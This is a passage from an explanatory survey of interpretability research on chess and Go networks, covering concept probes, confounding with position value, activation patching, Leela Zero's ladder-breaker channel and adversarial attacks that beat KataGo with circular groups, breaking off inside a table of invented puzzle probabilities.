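The low probe score for king safety reflected a weakness in the human definition rather than poor judgement by the network. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the network and the hand-written function disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network was more realistic. They conclude that the network has found a different and better way to assess king safety.

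The network also detected forks, mating attacks and pawns that were about to promote, which the hand-written version could detect only with search. So a network can learn to detect such threats without also learning a policy. This complicates McGrath and colleagues' account of the outliers. Stockfish's search also plays out exchanges for its neural network, yet the network learned to detect many threats. AlphaZero may have learned to anticipate captures because that helps to predict who wins, whether or not its search tends to stop halfway through an exchange.

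### Does a high score mean that a concept matters?

Pálsson and Björnsson's 2024 paper tests whether the concepts that probes predict best also matter most for playing well. They trained six versions of the Stockfish 15.1 network, removing every position that contained one particular concept from each version's training data. Each version then played 9,000 games against one trained on the full data.

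| Concept missing from the training data | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be useless, and the Elo loss from removing it was too small to distinguish from zero. Across the six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe on the normal network had a moderate correlation of 0.69 with the Elo loss, but there were some large discrepancies. The probes did almost equally well on the bishop pair and the knight pair, but losing the bishop-pair concept lowered Elo by about twice as much. Chess writers agree that having two bishops is a real asset, unlike having two knights.

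The drop in a probe's accuracy when the network had not seen the concept in training was a better guide. The correlation with the Elo loss rose to 0.83 for linear probes and reached 0.92 for probes that were small neural networks. Six concepts are too few to trust these exact figures, and removing positions may also have removed other useful knowledge. Still, the results are a good reason not to rank AlphaZero's concepts by r². Even if the probes recover mobility better than king safety, mobility may not matter more to AlphaZero's play.

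### Chess transformers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies probes to a chess-playing transformer. The early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and the deeper layers matched them less well, despite playing better. Accuracy also dropped on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting squares of the back-rank pieces. The paper concludes that the network's grasp of human concepts is shallow and weakens as the network optimises for performance.

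The decline with depth resembles what McGrath and colleagues found for threats and imbalance. The doubt about linear probes is less serious here, because the study also used neural networks as probes. The Chess960 result is harder to interpret because, if the probes were trained on ordinary positions, they may have failed on the unfamiliar ones even though the network still represented the concepts.

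*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the Stockfish 8 concepts to Leela in a different way. It measures how the moves that each layer favours would change each concept's value, for example whether they tend to increase mobility. A probe gives less direct evidence of what Leela favours, because a layer may contain accurate information about mobility and still favour moves that reduce it.

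## Separating a concept from the value of the position

Chess players tend to name features that help to win games, such as mobility, king safety and the bishop pair, and not features such as having exactly five pawns on dark squares. Most human chess concepts therefore correlate with winning, which AlphaZero's network is trained to predict. Once the network estimates a position's value well, a probe can use that estimate to guess at many of these concepts, even if the network never computes them.

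In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) measured how strong this link can be. They asked language models to propose motifs, which are yes-or-no features of a position written as short programs, and ran them on 200,000 positions from Lichess games. According to Stockfish, the player to move was ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns in half of the positions and behind by the same amount in the other half. The player to move had more material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. In this sample, someone who knew only which side was winning could correctly guess whether the player to move had more material 78% of the time.

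The method keeps a motif only if it is at least slightly more common in winning positions, which is roughly how human chess vocabulary must have grown. But most of the motifs it kept predict the result much less well than material does. The typical motif was 2.5 to 9 percentage points more common in winning positions than in losing ones, depending on the language model. For one motif about pins and similar attacks along lines, the gap was 1.16 points, so a probe that read only the position's value would barely beat guessing at whether the motif was present. Confounding with value is probably severe for material and for Stockfish's total score, and nearly harmless for some tactical details. Researchers can measure it for each concept before they train any probes.

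### How much value can explain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that mobility has a correlation of 0.7 with the network's value across the test positions. A probe that read only the value would reach an r² of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which looks like decent evidence that the network represents mobility. Now suppose that a probe with access to all of a layer's activations reaches 0.60. Value leaves 0.51 of the variation in mobility unexplained, and the full probe accounts for another 0.11:

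(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.22

The probe has recovered about 22% of what value leaves over.

In a second hypothetical example, control of open files has a correlation of only 0.2 with the value of the position. A probe using only the value would reach an R² of 0.04. If the full probe reaches 0.50, it explains (0.50 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about 48%, of the variance that value does not explain. The evidence that the network represents open files is therefore stronger than the evidence for mobility, even though mobility has the higher raw score.

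The calculation shows only how much of the score the position's value cannot explain, so the 22% is not an estimate of how well the network represents mobility. The network may compute mobility properly and then use it to work out the value, in which case much of the 0.49 also reflects real information about mobility.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder when the two occur together in the data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as one of the two main difficulties with probing in any field. Changing the type of linear probe does not help much. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* looks for a direction in activation space along which positions with a concept score higher than positions without it. If the concept helps a player win, a direction that represents only the value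 of the position would also meet this criterion on average.

### Baselines and arbitrary labels

McGrath and colleagues' comparisons with the raw input and an untrained network only partly separate a concept from the value of the position. Value depends heavily on material, a weighted count of pieces, so a linear probe can read that part directly from the input. The rest of the value estimate comes with training. A probe that read only the value would therefore improve during training and beat both baselines, just as a probe that read mobility would.

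*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses the same kind of baseline for Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of Othello moves. Probes could reconstruct the board from the model's activations, but similar probes failed on a copy with random parameters.

A probe may also do well because it is flexible enough to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, an earlier language model. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of these tags to each distinct word and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These assignments are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task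 and on the control task selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large neural network probe can memorise nearly everything, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also correct a misleading baseline comparison. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, which makes it look as if training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

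A control task, unlike McGrath and colleagues' random targets, must base its labels on something that recurs in new positions, as words recur in new sentences. For example, a researcher could randomly assign yes or no to each of the 64 squares, then give every position the label of the square White's king is on.

That version is open to an objection in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) that control tasks assume the representation does not already contain the information needed to predict the arbitrary labels. AlphaZero's input has a separate grid for the king, so even a linear probe on the raw input could get every label right. A high score on the control task would then reflect the input format rather than an overly flexible probe. In that paper, a new probing method scored 74.5% on arbitrary word tags, which made it look like the least selective method compared, although the paper's other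 experiments suggested the opposite.

Testing a probe on arbitrary labels does not show whether it relies on the value of the position. In the invented example, a probe that used only the value would score 0.49 on mobility and close to zero on the random king squares, so it would look highly selective.

A better control for this purpose keeps the link between the labels and the confounder but removes any other pattern in the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for language models. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same point in the reasoning and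 trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes it reports from its main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The same design would work for chess. A researcher would sort positions into narrow bands of value and shuffle the mobility scores within each band. The shuffled scores would keep almost the same correlation with value but would otherwise be unrelated to the position. In the invented example, a control probe could reach about 0.49, which is again 0.11 below the real probe's 0.60.

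### Holding value fixed

Regression is a more direct way to remove value. The researcher predicts mobility from value, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on the remainder. A probe that uses only the value should then score zero.

The relationship between a concept and value is usually nonlinear. An extra rook raises the value a lot in an even position but hardly at all when the player is already two queens ahead, because the value cannot rise much further. Subtracting a linear fit therefore leaves some of value's influence in the remainder. A flexible curve, or a separate average for each band of value, works better. The researcher should also use the network's own value, since a probe could be reading that value and Stockfish's evaluation of the same position may differ from it.

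A bigger problem is that the subtraction creates new correlations. Suppose, again with invented quantities, that value is simply mobility plus king safety, and that these two are unrelated and vary equally:

value = mobility + safety

Mobility then has a correlation of about 0.71 with value, close to the figure in the first example. The best prediction of mobility from value is half the value, so the remainder is

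mobility − value / 2 = (mobility − safety) / 2

King safety is now part of the target, so a probe that read only king safety could account for half of the variation in the remainder, even though king safety was originally unrelated to mobility. This would happen in real chess too. If two positions are equally good for one side but its pieces are less mobile in the first, that side must have some other advantage there to make up for it. Researchers can guard against this by regressing out other known concepts along with value, but that removes even more of what the network may have computed about mobility.

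Matching positions by value avoids the need to choose a curve. The researcher pairs positions that have nearly the same value but differ in the concept, then trains and tests the probe only on these pairs. A probe that detects only value should be right half the time. Since the middle layers can represent value differently even when the final values match, it would be sensible to train a second probe for value on the same layer and check that it cannot distinguish positions with the concept from those without it.

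The positions in matched pairs are unusual, however. In Press and Golubev's sample, the player to move was ahead in material in only 5,500 of the 100,000 losing positions. A player who is ahead in material but losing probably has a king in danger or badly placed pieces, so a probe could detect those problems instead of the extra material. Probing for king safety on the same pairs would show how serious this confound is. If the pairs also differ systematically in king safety, the researcher needs to match on that as well.

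No study of chess networks from 2025 or 2026 appears to have controlled for value directly, although several have built pairs of positions that would be easy to adapt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests language models on 500 pairs of positions one move apart. It accepts a pair only if the written descriptions of the two boards are nearly identical and Stockfish's evaluations differ by at least 0.8 pawns. Keeping the first condition but requiring similar evaluations would produce pairs closely matched on value. *DeepChess* (2017) used handmade pairs in which only one position had a certain feature, such as an extra piece. It tested whether a network preferred the better position, so the pairs were meant to differ in value.

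Press and Golubev also test their motifs on near misses, positions that share the early moves of a good line but in which the player has since lost the advantage. Near misses expose motifs such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which fit the examples shown to a language model but have little to do with who is better. The test works well for finding motifs that explain an advantage, but it cannot separate a concept from value, because a motif that tracked value perfectly would get a perfect score.

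### Changing the position or the activations

Even a perfect match does not show that the network uses the concept. A researcher could test this by changing the concept on the board and seeing how the network responds, but one change often forces another. In McGrath and colleagues' example, a pinned queen cannot move without exposing its king to check. If the attacker is a rook, taking it off the board removes the threat to the queen without giving check, but it also removes the pin and changes the material by five points. Moving the queen or removing the rook would probably change the value of the position too. A researcher could restore the balance by removing a piece elsewhere, but that would change other concepts.

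Changing the activations gets around the rules of chess. A common method, often called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's weights:

new activations = old activations + α × w / ‖w‖

Here w is the probe's vector of weights for the concept, ‖w‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the change. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses this formula to alter a transformer's internal representation of a board, then checks whether the transformer's predicted moves change as expected.

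The problem with steering is that a network's activations depend on one another. A real position with high mobility also has open lines, advanced pieces and squares that the opponent cannot defend, and all of these affect the activations. Steering raises only the activations for mobility, so the later layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

In AlphaZero, some edited states are strictly impossible. If w has negative entries, adding it can push some activations below zero, which the ReLU at the end of each block normally prevents. An edit can also be too large. If activations from real positions typically vary by about 1 along w, then α = 10 moves them far outside the range that occurred in training. Activation patching is safer because the new activations come from a real position, but they may still not fit with the activations that the researcher left unchanged.

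*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) partly checks for this in a newer Leela network. It scaled the change to each feature by factors from −2 to 2 and measured the effect on the policy. The average correlation between factor and effect was 0.96, so the effects were roughly proportional. A sudden jump at some factor would have suggested that the network had stopped working normally. But a proportional response does not show that the network is in a state that a real position could produce.

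It also doesn't rule out value. In the invented example, the mobility probe's weights would probably draw partly on the value estimate, because that improves the probe's predictions. Steering along those weights would make the position look better to the rest of the network as well as more mobile, so the value output would rise even if the network made no use of mobility. One could first remove from w the component along a value probe's weights, then look at how the network chooses between moves of equal value that differ in mobility. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* runs a similar check when it steers Leela, but it tests move type as the rival explanation instead of value.

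### Represented and used

Hex is a good game for testing whether a network represents a concept and whether the concept shows in its play. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. There are no draws. Hex players have names for useful patterns, such as the bridge, which is two stones of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

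Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, tested for nine such concepts in a version of AlphaZero trained on Hex. They trained probes to detect each concept from the network's activations and used shuffled boards as a control. They also ran behavioural tests on positions where a player who handled the concept correctly had a forced win. To pass these tests, the network had to play the right moves, regardless of the probe results.

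During training, AlphaZero with search began to play in line with the concepts before the probes could find them in the network. Search can discover the right reply to an attack on a bridge by trying it out, without any stored knowledge of bridges. A full engine can therefore play in line with a concept that its network does not yet represent.

Lovering and colleagues also found that the last layers best represented concepts from short-term endgame play, while the middle layers better represented longer-term concepts. The value of the position could explain part of this, because a pattern that settles the game within a few moves almost determines the winner, and the network's estimate of the winner should be clearest near its last layers. The shuffled boards do not rule this out, because shuffling the stones destroys both the pattern and the information about who is winning. The behavioural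 tests have a similar limit, because using the concept correctly in a forced win is the same as winning. On small boards, where computers can solve Hex completely, one could compare positions that have the same winner with and without the pattern.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a counterfactual study to test whether changing the network's representation of a concept changes its moves. The probes and behavioural tests could therefore both succeed for unrelated reasons.

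In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) show that this worry is realistic. They studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human chess players at a chosen skill level. They picked positions where it blunders at the lowest level and finds the best move at the highest. Changing only the level raised the share of best moves from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Yet the average accuracy of linear probes for 172 concepts stayed at about 96% across all levels.

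They also strengthened internal features associated with the relevant concepts, which at the lowest levels raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%, so the improvement did not come from just any disturbance to the network. It could still have come from a general push towards stronger play. Comparing the concept features with features that track value would be a stricter test.

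Another experiment gives some evidence against a general push. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, making a separate version for each concept. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest levels to 82.8%, but each version lost much of its advantage on positions that involved other concepts. Because the retraining used the correct moves as targets, it shows that Maia-2's activations contain enough information to find these moves, but not that the original network uses the concepts to choose them.

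## Testing Go networks for ladders, liberties and the terms of commentary

In chess, mobility and king safety usually change gradually, and the value of the position tends to change with them. Ladders in Go allow a sharper test because one stone on the far side of the board can reverse the result of a fight. A researcher can add that stone, change nothing else, and see whether the network's preferred move changes as a Go player would expect.

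### A chase across the board

A group with only one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. In a ladder, the defender escapes from atari by adding a stone, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one of them and puts the group back in atari. As these moves repeat, the group grows into a staircase that runs diagonally across the board. If the staircase reaches the edge, the defender runs out of liberties and loses every stone in it. If it first meets another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the group connects to that stone and escapes, leaving the attacker's stones scattered and weak.

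Moving the staircase one point diagonally takes four moves, so a long ladder can last for dozens of moves. Hardly any of them involves a choice, so a player can read the ladder by following its path to see what it hits first. A network could reach the right answer by following the moves too, or it could use a shortcut, such as checking whether the defender has a stone anywhere on the diagonal.

Human players learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, did not. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how its play developed over about three days of training. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory, influence and life and death (which groups can survive). To the researchers' surprise, it understood ladders only "much later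 in training". The paper doesn't give a time for this, and the remark applies to the whole program, including its search.

*ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes another re-creation of DeepMind's method and reports a test of the network on 100 ladder positions. The network improved but still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

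One likely reason for the delay is that a network cannot learn ladders gradually. It can learn to judge small groups before large ones, but reading only part of a ladder is of little use.

### How Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for the parts of a network that respond to ladder breakers. Du chose Leela Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaGo Zero, over KataGo, a stronger open-source program, because KataGo's input includes ready-made information about ladders and liberties. Leela Zero's input contains only the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. Its network has 40 blocks, or layers, with 256 channels each. Each channel has one activation for every point on the board.

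Du built 50 pairs of artificial boards and ran the network on them without search. Both boards in a pair showed the start of the same ladder, with the attacker to move, but only one had a ladder breaker. Without the breaker, the move that continues the ladder had an average log probability of −0.925, which corresponds to a probability of 39.7%. With the breaker, the average was −3.375, or 3.4%. Du used only two starting lengths because the network did much worse on ladders that started longer or shorter.

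Du then took activations from the board with the breaker and patched them into the network as it processed the other board. The measure was

effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

where each L is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 100% means that the network treats the ladder as if the breaker were there.

Patching only channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. Given the averages above, that would lower the ladder move's probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

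Channel 118 responds to the breaker at about the earliest layer possible. Information in this network travels at most two points per layer in any direction. On one of Du's boards, the breaker is too far away to influence the ladder move in fewer than four layers, and by layer 4 the channel already differs sharply between the two boards. Playing that ladder out would take more than 20 moves, and it seems unlikely that a few layers could follow that many moves one by one.

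Du also moved one of the attacker's stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The policy changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel therefore probably represents something like "the opponent has a stone out along this diagonal", and other parts of the network determine whether there is a ladder for that stone to break. This result also makes confounding with value less likely, since the distant stone should matter much less to the game once the ladder is gone.

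On boards this simple, Leela Zero seems to recognise a breaker rather than calculate the chase. Placing an attacker's stone on the path in front of the breaker would test this. The chase would then end in capture before it reached the breaker, so a network that followed the moves would still favour the ladder, while one that only checked the diagonal for a defender's stone would wrongly avoid it. Patching in the opposite direction would also be a stricter test, as with the knight sacrifice on g6.

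Du could explain much less about how the network computes channel 118. Path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together they accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect. These results also apply only to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Two of Du's collaborators found what appear to be similar channels for the other three directions. A convolutional network has to learn each direction separately, whereas a human player needs to learn ladders only once because turning the board makes no difference to the game.

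### Players' comments as labels

A rule for a simple ladder breaker is easy to write, but much of Go's vocabulary is harder to define. Players say they have sente when they hold the initiative, and good shape when their stones work well together. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) avoided writing definitions by using players' comments on real games.

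The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service that ran until 2016 and was unrelated to ladders on the board. Members submitted games, and stronger volunteers reviewed them move by move. The researchers used 9,524 games and their 458,182 comments, which had a median length of 14 words. They chose the 30 terms from an online Go dictionary that appeared most often in the comments. For each comment, they recorded which of these terms it contained, and which of 60 control words, such as "white", "three" and "hope".

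For comparison, they wrote rules that detect four patterns directly on the board: walls, eyes, cuts and ladders. A wall, for example, is a row of at least four stones of the same colour. An eye is an empty area that one player's stones completely surround.

Tomlin and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer of two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played like a strong amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play. They scored each probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen position with the label above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

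| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated captures at the same place | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
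| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | How well a group's stones work together | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The probes predicted Go terms significantly better than control words, and better from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it. However, the highest scores may depend heavily on the stage of the game. Pincers, joseki and fuseki belong mainly to the opening, when there are few stones on the board, so a probe could predict these terms quite well just by estimating the number of stones. Comparing only positions with similar numbers of stones would show how well the probes do without that cue.

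Strategic terms were not consistently harder to predict than tactical ones. The probes did better on "influence" than on "atari" or "cut". The difference between the words and the four rule-based patterns was larger. Probes for the patterns had an average AUC of 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on the self-play network, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words.

Much of this gap must come from the comments. A wall is among the simplest patterns on the board, yet the probes for the word "wall" reached only 0.70 and 0.74. Go reviewers, like chess commentators, often leave out the obvious and sometimes mention things that never happened in the game. A score of 0.63 for "sente" is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent the concept.

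A high score can also be misleading, since the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, above nearly all the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words correlate with certain Go concepts, which the probes could be detecting instead.

The rule-based patterns were easiest to read from early layers, and the words used in comments from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that comments describe more abstract ideas, which the networks build up gradually. Another possible explanation is that the later layers contain more information about the next move. Reviewers comment on moves, so a network's preference for a certain corner move might be enough to predict the word "joseki". A probe trained only on the policy would be a useful baseline, as a probe trained only on value is for chess concepts.

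Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns. The rule for identifying them finds a group with one liberty that would have exactly two if its owner added a stone. It ignores who would win the chase, so these probes test whether a network detects the start of a ladder, a question Du's study left open. The imitation network did worse than ELF OpenGo on this pattern, even though its input marked how many liberties the stones had.

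### Counting liberties

A person can count a group's liberties by going around its edge, but a network has to combine information from every part of the group, whatever its size and shape. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a Go-playing language model on 1,000 pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differ by a small local change, so the same move gives atari in only one of them. The model identified both cases correctly in only 14.6% of pairs and answered "atari" both times in 58.1%. It made more mistakes on larger groups. The test covers only the model's answers, not its activations, but it shows how a model can respond to the usual signs of atari without counting liberties correctly.

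A reader's comment on Du's study points out that expert players care more about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group than about its number of liberties. The move count may therefore be a better quantity to look for. Suppose a group has two liberties, and the opponent must connect some stones elsewhere before filling one of them safely. Capturing the group then takes three moves. If a network computes this "fighting" count, a probe for literal liberties will make errors even when the network evaluates the group well.

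### How circular groups beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a much more serious failure. They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run that copy's network to predict its replies, but had no direct access to the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

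The adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It first plays a small group that looks doomed, which KataGo surrounds with the ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. In the game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that any human of its usual strength would have found easily.

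The adversary otherwise plays poorly. It ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, a beginner, beat it. The trap is simple enough for people to copy. Another researcher, an expert player, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

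KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own. In one defence, KataGo and its adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which was weaker than KataGo but played at about the level of the best humans when given enough search.

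| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on circular groups | 4,096 | 47% of 400 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on circular groups | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
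| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues trained the adversaries for the first five rows, and Tseng and colleagues trained those for the last four. The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries differed, including in how long they were trained. More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had just made the losing mistake and gave it a billion simulations for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

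All the attacks in the table rely on a circular group, but its size, location and the stones inside it vary. Tseng and colleagues report that these variations make little difference to a human defender. A defence against one version often failed against the next, so KataGo probably learned to handle particular kinds of circular group rather than learning a general way to judge them.

### Why a ring might look safe

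Wu hypothesizes that the network counts the same liberties more than once. If it adds up a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, the total would stop at the end of an open chain but return to its starting point in a ring. Unable to detect the repetition, the network would count the same liberties again, overestimate the total and treat the group as safe.

KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, which is a difficulty for this account. The network would have to ignore them or overcount something it computes for itself. In the comment on Du's study, KataGo's developer suggests that researchers look at eyes instead. The opponent cannot capture a group with two separate eyes, whatever else is on the board. If the network carries part of an eye around the ring and counts it twice, it will treat the group as permanently safe. Extra liberties would not mislead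 it so consistently, because a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes.

The vision transformer lost to the same kind of attack, although it can move information between distant parts of the board in a single layer. This counts against convolutions, which seemed a likely cause because they pass information only between nearby points. The transformer could still have learned to count from neighbour to neighbour, so the double-counting hypothesis remains possible. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. Circular groups are rare in normal games, and an opponent with the same weakness will not exploit it.

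All of this is inferred from how the programs play, but Wang and colleagues also looked inside the 2022 KataGo network. They used pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one position and broken in the other. In a pair they built by hand, the change did not affect the score, the best moves, or any group's liberties or chances of survival, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, and it does not depend on any theory of how the network counts.

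In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board between the complete and the broken ring. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the 2022 network with a version trained on circular groups. As a control, they made a similar small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels did not stand out.

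This analysis compared activations on a handful of positions, without any patching. It shows that these channels respond to complete rings, but the response could be a consequence of the misjudgement rather than its cause. Wang and colleagues note that differences between the two versions of KataGo begin to grow several layers earlier. A researcher could test for causation by copying the channels' activations from the broken ring into the complete one and checking whether KataGo's value estimate becomes accurate. To support Wu's hypothesis in particular, they would also need to find an activation that matches the number of eyes in open chains and exceeds it in rings.

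## Choosing chess positions that require calculation

In a Go ladder, a researcher can add one distant stone and know beforehand how it should change the best move. Chess tactics don't follow a regular path as ladders do, so anyone who wants to test a chess network for look-ahead has to search for suitable positions, and most are useless for this. Suppose Black has just captured a knight on e5 and a white pawn can take back. A network might take back because it has learned that recaptures are usually good, or because it has followed the line several moves further. It plays the same move either way, so a researcher can't tell from the move whether the network looked ahead.

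Intervening on Leela's activations in ordinary positions would not settle whether it looks ahead, either. If Leela relied on patterns in nine positions out of ten and looked ahead in the tenth, the average effect of future moves across all ten would be faint. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they point out that human players also judge many positions without calculating. They wanted positions where a simple rule would probably fail but Leela still finds the right move.

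### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which software had selected from human games. In every puzzle they used, the principal variation has at least three moves: one by the solver, the opponent's reply and the solver's follow-up. Some lines are longer, but few contain more than three moves by the solver.

They then compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela. For the 2nd and 3rd moves, each network received the position with the earlier moves already played. A high probability for the 3rd move therefore means that the network finds the move once it reaches that position, but doesn't show that it foresaw the move.

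The first cutoff removes easy puzzles. Jenner and colleagues dropped any puzzle in which the small network gave more than 10% probability to one of the solver's moves. A network of this size can store common patterns but probably cannot calculate much, so a move it finds may well follow from a simple rule.

Leela, on the other hand, had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%. This makes every one of them Leela's first choice, so the researchers have a correct decision to explain and know which future moves to look for. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may have looked ahead along any one of many wrong lines, and the researchers wouldn't know which to look for in the activations.

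The last cutoff required the small network to give the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, a probability of at least 50%, so that the reply is fairly obvious. If the opponent had several good replies, the 3rd move would depend on which one was played, and no probe could reliably predict it from the starting position. The solver's moves need no such check, because Lichess already guarantees a single winning move at each step. Because Leela rarely has to compare replies in these puzzles, they are poorly suited to testing for search, though they can test for look-ahead along a single line.

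About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed, and most of the others failed because the small network could solve them. Jenner and colleagues set the cutoffs by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting. They did not adjust the cutoffs after seeing their experimental results. With three cutoffs to adjust, doing so could easily have led them to whichever set gave the largest effects.

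The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reused these puzzles and built on the published code, but gives the small network's cutoffs as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reapplied the criteria and got 23,601 puzzles, close to the original number. Each cutoff serves the same purpose in both versions, but anyone rebuilding the set should check the code.

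### Two invented puzzles

In the first puzzle, Black's king stands on h8 behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a rook on f8. White has a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. White moves the queen to g8, next to the king. The king cannot take the queen because the knight protects it, so the rook has to. With the rook on g8, the king has no free square, and the knight moves to f7 with checkmate.

In the second, White's knight moves from b5 to c7, where it forks the king on e8 and the rook on a8. The king moves to d8 and the knight takes the rook. All the probabilities below are invented too.

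| Probability | Cutoff | Queen sacrifice | Knight fork |
|---|---|---|---|
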